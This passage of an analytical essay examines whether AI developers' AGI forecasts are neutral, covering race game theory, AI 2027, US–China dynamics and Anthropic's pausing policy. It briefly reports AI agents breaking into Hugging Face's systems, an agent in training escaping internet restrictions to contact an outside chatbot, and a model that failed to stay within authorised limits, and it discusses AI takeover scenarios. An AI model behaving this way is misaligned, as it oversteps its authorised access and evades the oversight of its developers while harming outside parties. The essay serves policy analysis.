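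Critics also argue that companies benefit when officials focus on AGI. *AGI Hype* compares policies aimed at AGI with policies aimed at narrower AI. It argues that companies do best if governments prepare for AGI and it never comes, because officials will have neglected copyright, transparency and concentrated economic power. The essay assumes that attention to one problem comes at the expense of the others. That is plausible for a small legislative staff, but a court can still rule on copyright while legislators work on a law about frontier models.

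### When urgency favours restraint

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reports.

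A few days before the signing, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The White House had evidently adopted the industry's word for the AI it was predicting. China's statement used a more guarded name, "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters and the Express Tribune.

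State laws go further because companies have to obey them. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents.

Companies' warnings about rapid progress may have contributed to the federal measures, and several of the executives who signed the accord had called for a slower pace that month. Another cause was a break-in that gave officials reason to worry regardless of any forecast. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, found that about 700 agents had taken part.

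The urgency did not persuade Trump to slow development either. On the Saturday before he signed the accord, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day he signed it, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. He was willing to have companies check their systems more carefully as long as they kept building them without slowing down.

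### AI 2027

The best-known attempt to warn governments that superintelligence could arrive soon came from outside the AI companies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes month by month how a fictional American company called OpenBrain might automate AI research and create superintelligence. In one ending the AI kills everyone, and in the other the developers slow down in time to bring it under control.

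Daniel Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI until 2024, when he left because he had lost confidence that it would handle AGI responsibly. Among his co-authors on *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable, and said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he could take no credit for the forecast itself.

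Kokotajlo and colleagues began by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. They added that they had no wish to hype AI. In a footnote, they acknowledged that people sometimes mix predictions with recommendations to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but wrote, "We emphatically are not doing this".

According to another footnote, 2027 was roughly the team's single most likely year for AGI, and their median date was somewhat later. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible while keeping it detailed, although every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. For example, ten independent steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all happening.

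Readers who remember only the title get a firmer prediction than the authors made. The team's later changes probably reached even fewer people. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that the team moved its forecasts for fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. In 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, announced that his median forecast for an automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

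*AI 2027* seems to have reached the White House within weeks of its publication. In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, apparently *AI 2027*, according to the *Irish Examiner*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI were getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

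Vance didn't dismiss the idea of a pause, which offers some comfort to Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors. But he immediately brought up the race with China, which fills much of *AI 2027*. He had argued against heavy regulation in Paris two months before the scenario came out, so it can't have given him that view. At most, it made a race he already believed in seem closer to its end.

### Whether to publish warnings

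Kokotajlo worries that a warning like his could be self-fulfilling. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he told the journalist Jasmine Sun that AI companies might use *AI 2027* in presentations to investors, or to argue that they had to cut corners on safety because China or a careless competitor would otherwise win. He said this keeps him awake "a bit". He was much less worried that AI models would learn to seize power by reading his story. He argued that developers shouldn't trust a system that is safe only if it never sees such stories.

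He defends publication partly by arguing that *AI 2027* makes little difference to companies' behaviour, since they would find another excuse to do what they already wanted. He also argues that publication helps more people see the danger, which they may then avoid. He compares silence to telling passengers on a bus heading for a cliff to keep quiet, in case the driver accelerates.

The defence is more convincing for companies than for governments. OpenAI already had its plans and investors before *AI 2027* appeared, but many officials had barely thought about superintelligence. If the scenario could change their minds as Kokotajlo hoped, it could also make them want the technology for themselves.

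The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down gave its makers free publicity and helped convince the White House that large language models were critical to the nation's survival. His main example is a dispute in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei resisted the use of Claude for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, turned against Anthropic and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says such warnings about AI "whet Hegseth's appetite".

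The example is weak evidence. Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason, and he doesn't show that Hegseth had read or heard any particular warning. The Pentagon had been using AI to analyse drone footage since 2017, and a defence secretary who had seen what Claude could already do might have wanted it regardless of when AGI was due. Marcus also says that the warnings were far too early, a claim that is harder to defend after the progress of 2026. But his central point doesn't depend on the warnings being premature, because a correct prediction that AI will soon decide wars would attract a defence secretary at least as much as a mistaken one.

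A reader who commented on *AGI Hype* believes that AGI is imminent and could cause human extinction, and that people should therefore stop building it. The reader complained that policymakers and funders accept the first two claims but disregard the conclusion.

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, the researcher Saffron Huang argues that *AI 2027* makes its scenario seem inevitable by emphasising accuracy and its authors' forecasting credentials, and that this makes a good outcome less likely. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, adds that precise-looking forecasts help people with something to sell. Defence contractors, for example, can use the fear of a Chinese victory to sell AI weapons.

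Kokotajlo's response to the charge of inevitability is to publish more scenarios. He describes *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures and ran a contest for alternatives, but it drew only about 15 entries, mostly of low quality. His team also planned further scenarios showing what should happen as well as what they expected. These might help with the reader's complaint, because an official who finished one would have a policy to adopt and not only a race to win.

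Staying silent has drawbacks too. Kokotajlo says that many people at AI companies expect something close to his scenario but are too busy building the technology to write about it. If outsiders who share that expectation kept it to themselves, officials would still hear the predicted dates, but mostly from companies that are asking them for power stations and contracts. Governments also need time to prepare. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect just over a year later. If officials first heard a credible warning six months before AGI arrived, a law passed that day with the same delay would take effect too late.

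Experts could instead brief officials in private, which would avoid exciting investors and rival companies. But officials who learned about AGI that way could pursue it in secret, as the American and British governments did with the atomic bomb, and voters would have no chance to object. The effect Marcus fears most is that officials become interested in the technology, and private briefings would not reduce that interest.

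## Race dynamics between companies and between states

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a company or country races if its main aim in developing AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. A race also needs an end point, which they take to be a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Rivals can compete for decades without racing, as carmakers do. Countries don't race for GDP in this sense, because no level of GDP would end the contest.

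Some writers doubt that the AI race has a finish line. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticises the US government for treating AI as a contest with one winner. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, Chinese laboratories would follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence, just as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb.

A predicted date can supply the finish line, since a short lead matters most when AGI seems close.

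### When beliefs about rivals matter

In an invented game, two developers each choose whether to pace their work, which leaves time for safety testing, or to race. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will race. The expected payoff is 4(1 − *p*) from pacing and 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p* from racing, so pacing is better only if *p* is below one third.

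At a *p* of 0.2, the developer paces, because pacing has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing 2.8. Then the rival announces an early date for AGI, and *p* rises to 0.4. The expected payoff is now 2.4 for pacing and 2.6 for racing, so the developer races, although the technology hasn't changed. If the rival sees this coming, it races too, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 they would each have got if both had paced. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The forecasts "both will pace" and "both will race" are both fixed points, because each comes true if both developers believe it.

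Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. The payoffs are 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. If the rival races with probability *p*, the expected payoff from racing is 1 + *p* higher than from holding back. An announcement that changes *p* can't reverse the developer's choice, because the developer would have raced anyway.

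Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race would be much more dangerous than its supporters admit, so their revised table gives racing together a payoff of only 1. They also cut the payoff for racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers, the expected payoff from racing is higher than that from holding back by *p*, the probability that the rival races, so even the slightest suspicion of the rival favours racing. They warn readers to rely only on the order of the figures, and they are more confident that racing changes what rivals *believe* about their incentives.

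An announcement can also change the payoffs. Suppose an early date makes being first look more valuable, raising the payoff for racing alone in the stag hunt from 3 to 3.5. Pacing is then better only if *p* is below one fifth. If the payoff rises above 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A prediction of rapid progress could therefore start a race even if developers learned nothing from it about their rivals' plans.

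### Models of dangerous races

Real developers can also choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

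For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | High enmity, skill matters more (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, even a very capable leader takes large risks if its rival is close behind. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

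Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case where teams don't know their own capability. Researchers knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. A developer that publishes a date for AGI tells everyone how hard it thinks the problem is, which removes some of that protective ignorance if others believe it.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model the chance of winning depends on the lead and on the race's *decisiveness*, *m*:

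Pr(first team wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is high, because a team can then greatly improve its chance of winning by sacrificing a little safety. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if *m* is high, above about 6 in the plotted case. At lower values, public knowledge makes the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

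Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect fast progress probably also think the race is decisive. If so, developers' predictions could make a race more dangerous by changing beliefs about how decisive it is (*m*), as well as about rivals. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly well when a bomb would be ready, and it greatly increased its spending. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain much of the increase.

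The danger grows further if the losing side's tests can also cause a disaster. Each side then bears the burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk, so both take fewer precautions.

In these models, whatever the teams learn about each other is true. But a developer may publicly predict an earlier date than it expects, to attract money or discourage rivals.

### The missile gap

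In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would give up an arms race it believed it was losing. But the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built faster. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy attacked the government for letting a "missile gap" open up.

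The gap favoured the United States, which had 40 of these missiles by 1961 to the Soviet Union's 4. By 1965 the American force had grown to more than 1,000.

The Soviet Union did not have hundreds of missiles when the Air Force expected it to, so the estimate was not self-fulfilling, but it helped bring about a real arms race. The Soviet Union later expanded its missile force, partly because it had backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and overtook the American total around 1970.

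The false estimate wasn't the only reason for the American build-up. The government had given its first intercontinental missile, Atlas, top priority in 1955, two years before the boasts. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 also showed that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States. The build-up continued even after better intelligence exposed the error. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the government in 1961 still had to plan for the missiles the Soviet Union *could* build. He said it would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The Air Force had been asking for far more missiles, so domestic politics also affected the number.

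Satellite photographs corrected the American count of Soviet missiles but did little to lower *p*, which in the game is the estimated chance that the Soviet Union would race from then on. An AI company that discovers its rival has exaggerated its progress could face the same problem, because the rival might still catch up.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

The current race may also have started with a mistaken belief about a rival. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. An earlier paper, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and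 ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), assessed the dangers of both talking about a race and actually racing, including pressure to cut corners on safety.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, traces how American companies spread this story. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company with large Pentagon contracts, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War".

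These examples show that companies had a motive to promote a race, but not whether China was in one. The evidence about China's own aims is more useful:

- The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about spreading AI through the economy.
- The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.
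- The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* likewise describes China as competing mainly on innovation, platforms and deployment. For example, China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government's plans suggest. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer plays down these ambitions because the companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But DeepSeek's R1 showed in 2025 that a Chinese lab could get close to the frontier cheaply, so spending is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a rival is.

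People who fear that China is racing can also reply that published plans reveal little about secret ones. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme for years and had built six bombs by 1990. Frontier AI is harder to hide, because it needs huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, but a government with capable AI companies could change course quickly. Public documents are therefore better evidence that China wasn't racing in early 2026 than that it won't race in 2028. For American policy, how soon China could start racing matters more than whether the story of a Chinese race began as a Western fiction.

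American talk of a race could lead China to start racing sooner. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China doesn't yet appear to be racing but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. In one sign of this, Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2025 complained that the new US AI Action Plan made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance.

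That is one person's remark, relayed by an American researcher, and it doesn't show that Beijing changed any policy. American export controls gave China a more concrete reason to build up its own AI industry than any prediction did, though developers' predictions may have influenced some of those controls.

The United States hasn't raced consistently either. Rendall and colleagues point to its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

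### Arguments for and against racing

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the case for racing the "dominance doctrine". The doctrine holds that once AI can do AI research, the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead will keep growing. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons and defences that could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. The doctrine assumes that people will stay in control of the AI.

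If it is right, falling behind is far worse than in the invented game. Suppose a country that paces while its rival races gets −12 instead of 0. Pacing is then better only if *p* is below one fifteenth (about 6.7%), so an American official who saw a 7% chance of a secret Chinese programme would have reason to race. This is close to what *Counter considerations on AI arms races* calls the "race thesis", that trying to reach dominance first is America's best bet even if it provokes a hostile reaction.

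In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same premise to argue against racing. If superintelligence would bring total military superiority, they argue, a race towards it could lead to war between great powers, human loss of control over the AI, or the erosion of liberal democracy. If these risks make racing together worth −12 as well, pacing is better for any *p* below 1. The two sides of this debate can agree completely about the power of superintelligence and China's plans, and still disagree about whether losing a race would be worse than racing together.

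The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would make America safer, because the country could use some of that time to work on alignment. Racing might also help safety research by producing the very capable systems that researchers may need, both to study and to assist them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this among the arguments for racing, although they reject the conclusion.

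Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking before America wins, and on the US government using its lead to improve safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can prioritize safety without risking its lead only if its rival is well behind, so a race that stays close never produces the lead that is supposed to justify racing.

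Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that an intelligence explosion would give any country a decisive advantage, because faster progress leaves less time for safety work and makes it more likely that no human controls the leading systems. They don't say whether a country should race against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think no opponent is certain to, and that holding back makes an opponent less likely to race. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the contributors debate whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI. Together they consider traditional arms control a poor fit and suggest alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

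In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no AGI race had begun. They noted that governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and leading laboratories, and anyone could download many frontier models. Their evidence is better for states than for companies, which have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two separate races, one between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, both "barely controlled" and limited only by money and physical resources.

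### Anthropic's policy on pausing

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards weren't good enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

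The old policy amounted to pacing regardless of *p*, which in the invented game gives a payoff of zero if the rival races. The new policy resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes more care the further ahead it is. But at most one developer can have a significant lead, so if every developer adopted such a policy, at most one would pause, and none would if the leading companies were level.

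Anthropic can't observe its lead directly, because its competitors' best systems may be unreleased. If OpenAI reports strong progress towards an automated researcher, Anthropic may conclude that its own lead is too small for it to pause. OpenAI's announcement would then make a pause less likely, even if OpenAI had exaggerated its progress.

The change has some merit, because a pause by a company that isn't ahead does little to slow the frontier, and a promise that rivals expect a company to break doesn't lower their estimate of *p*. Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same is a sensible strategy for a stag hunt, but it doesn't settle which developer should act first.

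It is unclear whether rivals' predictions influenced the policy change. In early 2026, competitors already had models about as capable as Anthropic's, which would have been reason enough for a company worried about falling behind to change its policy.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

If announcements can raise *p*, they might also lower it. From July to September 2026, people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower pace, including in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would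 match the commitment on evaluators.

The economist Robert Aumann explained in 1990 why talk alone may not help in a stag hunt. In the invented game, a developer that plans to race still wants its rival to pace, because it gets 3 if it races alone and 2 if both race. It would call for restraint whatever it planned to do, so the rival learns almost nothing from the call. Embedded evaluators are more persuasive because the company gives up some secrecy to host them and they could report a broken promise. But the pledge Altman matched was to let evaluators in, not to slow down.

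Other leaders didn't join in. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns on its own, according to ETV Bharat. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though with restricted access at first. Neither launch broke a pledge, and both companies must have begun the work well before the essay, but the launches gave rivals no sign of a slower pace.

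OpenAI did slow down. By 25 September it had said it would pause training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. These decisions required sacrifices, so they are better evidence of restraint than an essay or a post.

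The timing suggests they had little to do with Amodei's essay or Altman's pledge. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training had got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reports. OpenAI had also paused some training in August, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic had suspended some of its riskier training that month. In the invented game, such incidents lower the payoff for racing. If they lower it by 1.5, whether or not the rival races, pacing is better until *p* reaches five sixths. A developer could therefore slow down without becoming more optimistic about its rivals.

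Spending plans and public predictions give no sign that the calls lowered *p* either. In October the largest cloud companies were planning to spend more on AI infrastructure than they had forecast in January, and by December Altman was predicting that progress would accelerate again in 2027. Data-centre contracts run for years, so a change of mind in September might not have affected spending plans by then. A better test would be to ask the people who plan training runs, before and after a rival's pledge, how likely they think the rival is to slow down.

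The evaluators could help or harm, depending on what they publish. If they confirm only that a company is keeping its safety commitments, its rivals have a reason to lower *p*. If they also reveal how capable its unreleased models are, two companies may learn that they are nearly level, which in a decisive race would give both a reason to cut corners.

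## Whether the announcements can be treated as neutral forecasts

If a developer's prediction can change what investors, officials and rivals do, it seems a mistake to treat it like an astronomer's date for an eclipse. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A neutral forecast does not influence what it predicts.
2. Developers' announcements influence how fast AI progresses.
3. Therefore, developers' announcements are not neutral forecasts.

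The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is true in only one of at least four senses of "neutral."

### Four meanings of "neutral"

A forecast can be called neutral if it has no effect on what it predicts. By that definition, developers' predictions of rapid progress aren't neutral if they influence the pace of AI development. Such an influence is plausible, although nobody has yet separated the effect of the predictions from the effect of developers' increasingly capable models.

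Nearly all public forecasts about people affect what people do. Parents may move house when a city forecasts a shortage of school places, and a central bank's inflation forecast can affect the pay rises that unions ask for. If those forecasts aren't neutral either, calling AI companies' announcements non-neutral does little to distinguish them from other forecasts. The size of the effects and who benefits from them matter more.

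Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, agree that AGI forecasts "are not neutral observations of an external reality", but they don't consider this influence on events a fault in itself. Shared dates can help people coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation, much as Moore's law helped chipmakers. They also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they may all err in the same direction. Such an error does more harm when everyone has planned around the same dates. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the RAND report, under human direction and review, so its assessment is not wholly independent of the companies it discusses.

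**No intention to influence.** A leaked memo can raise share prices even if its author never expected outsiders to read it. A forecast can therefore influence people without anyone intending it to, and in this sense the first premise is false. Developers are also sometimes open about wanting to influence people. OpenAI wrote that it published its September 2026 figures on AI-assisted research partly to encourage a norm of disclosure. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Both statements aimed to change what other people do, but neither asked anyone to make the predicted progress arrive sooner.

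A forecast can also be called neutral if the forecaster has no stake in the outcome. AI developers do have a stake, since they would profit from rapid progress whether or not they ever published a date. Their influence on progress doesn't prove that they have this stake, because influence doesn't imply self-interest. A government statistician can move markets with an unemployment forecast and gain nothing from it, while an investor with a fortune at stake can keep a forecast secret. Pachocki's call for mandatory rules isn't free of self-interest either, since such rules would also slow OpenAI's rivals.

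Forecasters can be neutral in the sense of being unbiased, which means their predictions are neither too early nor too late on average. An unbiased forecast can still have a large effect. For example, announcing AGI in five years might attract the funding that makes it arrive in five. A stake in the outcome is a reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't prove any. Bookmakers stand to win or lose a lot of money on horse races, and their odds are usually quite accurate because mistakes are expensive. AI companies may lose much less from a mistaken date. The only way to find out whether their predictions are biased is to compare them with what happened.

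### Predictions that have come due

Most of the dates developers gave for AGI and automated researchers had not passed by September 2026. Other predictions are too vague to check. In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg predicted that AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" of one project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). OpenAI's expectation that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 is also hard to prove wrong. Two announcements are specific enough to examine.

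On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He didn't make clear whose code he meant. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that the 90% figure was nowhere near true across the software industry. When a columnist at The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, Claude gave it an F, though this was a chatbot's estimate rather than a measurement.

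Amodei disagreed, saying in October 2025 that the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. This was a much narrower claim than the original prediction. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably adopted the same narrow reading, but still doubted that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code.

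Part of the disagreement may be about which code to count. If an engineer has Claude write 900 lines of throwaway test scripts and then types 100 lines of the finished product by hand, AI has written 90% of all the code but none of the code that customers will use.

The twelve-month prediction was somewhat more accurate. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) reported in January 2026 that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, hadn't written any code for more than two months. Cherny isn't a typical programmer, since his job is to make Claude Code succeed. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. On that measure, Anthropic had probably still not reached 90% eight months after the first deadline. Amodei was right about the direction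 of change but overestimated its speed. He could also help make the prediction come true at Anthropic by encouraging his staff to use Claude.

The second announcement is OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern, which the company itself declared met on 6 September 2026. It reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. That month, its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025.

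OpenAI added several caveats of its own:

- Its measurements are preliminary, and some of the easiest figures to collect are hard to interpret.
- Its computing power had also grown, which could explain some of the extra experiments.
- Overall research will probably not speed up as much as these figures, because other bottlenecks remain.
- People still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.
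- Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded, and it left out cases with uncertain outcomes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. An agent could spend eight hours on a task a person would finish in one.

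None of this refutes OpenAI's claim, because its definition of an intern allows for human direction. But the definition also includes tasks lasting a few days, while the intervention figure covers tasks of at most one day. OpenAI has declared its own goal met and published some supporting evidence. A goal is also a statement of intent, so meeting it is weaker evidence of a company's forecasting skill than correctly predicting something outside its control would be.

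Two cases can't establish that developers' dates are biased, because a single miss is compatible with almost any level of forecasting skill. If a company made 20 predictions and gave each a 70% chance, about 14 should come true. If only 6 did, that would be good evidence of overconfidence.

Counting hits and misses also overlooks false predictions that still have a large effect, for example by speeding up progress. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) discusses experiments in which people could give some of their resources to a common pool. A strong version of economic theory predicted that they would give nothing. Most groups gave 40% to 60%, but economics graduate students gave only about 20%. Researchers disagree about whether studying economics makes people more selfish or selfish people choose economics. If studying economics is responsible, the theory moved behaviour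 much closer to its prediction, though the prediction was still false. Amodei's prediction could likewise have led software companies to adopt AI tools sooner without coming true on time.

### What a correct prediction proves

When a company meets a date it has published, people tend to conclude that its research was going as well as it said. That conclusion is weaker if the publicity helped the company meet the date.

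In an invented example, an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's research is on track regardless of publicity. If the developer keeps its date to itself, it has a 60% chance of meeting the date if it is on track and a 10% chance if it isn't. The developer then meets the date. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it was on track is now

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

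If the developer publishes the date, the publicity attracts money and staff. They help a little if the research is on track, raising the chance of success to 70%, and a lot if it isn't, raising that chance to 35%. Success now gives

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.35) = 0.46

In this example, if a developer meets its published date, an investor who ignores the effect of publication will be 72% confident that the developer was on track, when 46% is justified. A missed date is nearly as informative when published as when kept secret, because the probability that the developer was on track falls to 17% if the date was published and 16% if it was secret.

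The effect can also go the other way, as Kopec shows with an election in which three people, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst thinks A will vote for X and therefore predicts that X will win. If the analyst says nothing, each voter tosses a coin. X's victory is then three times as likely if the analyst is right about A as it is if the analyst is wrong. This number, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strongly the victory supports the analyst's view. Kopec gives three ways in which announcing the prediction could change it:

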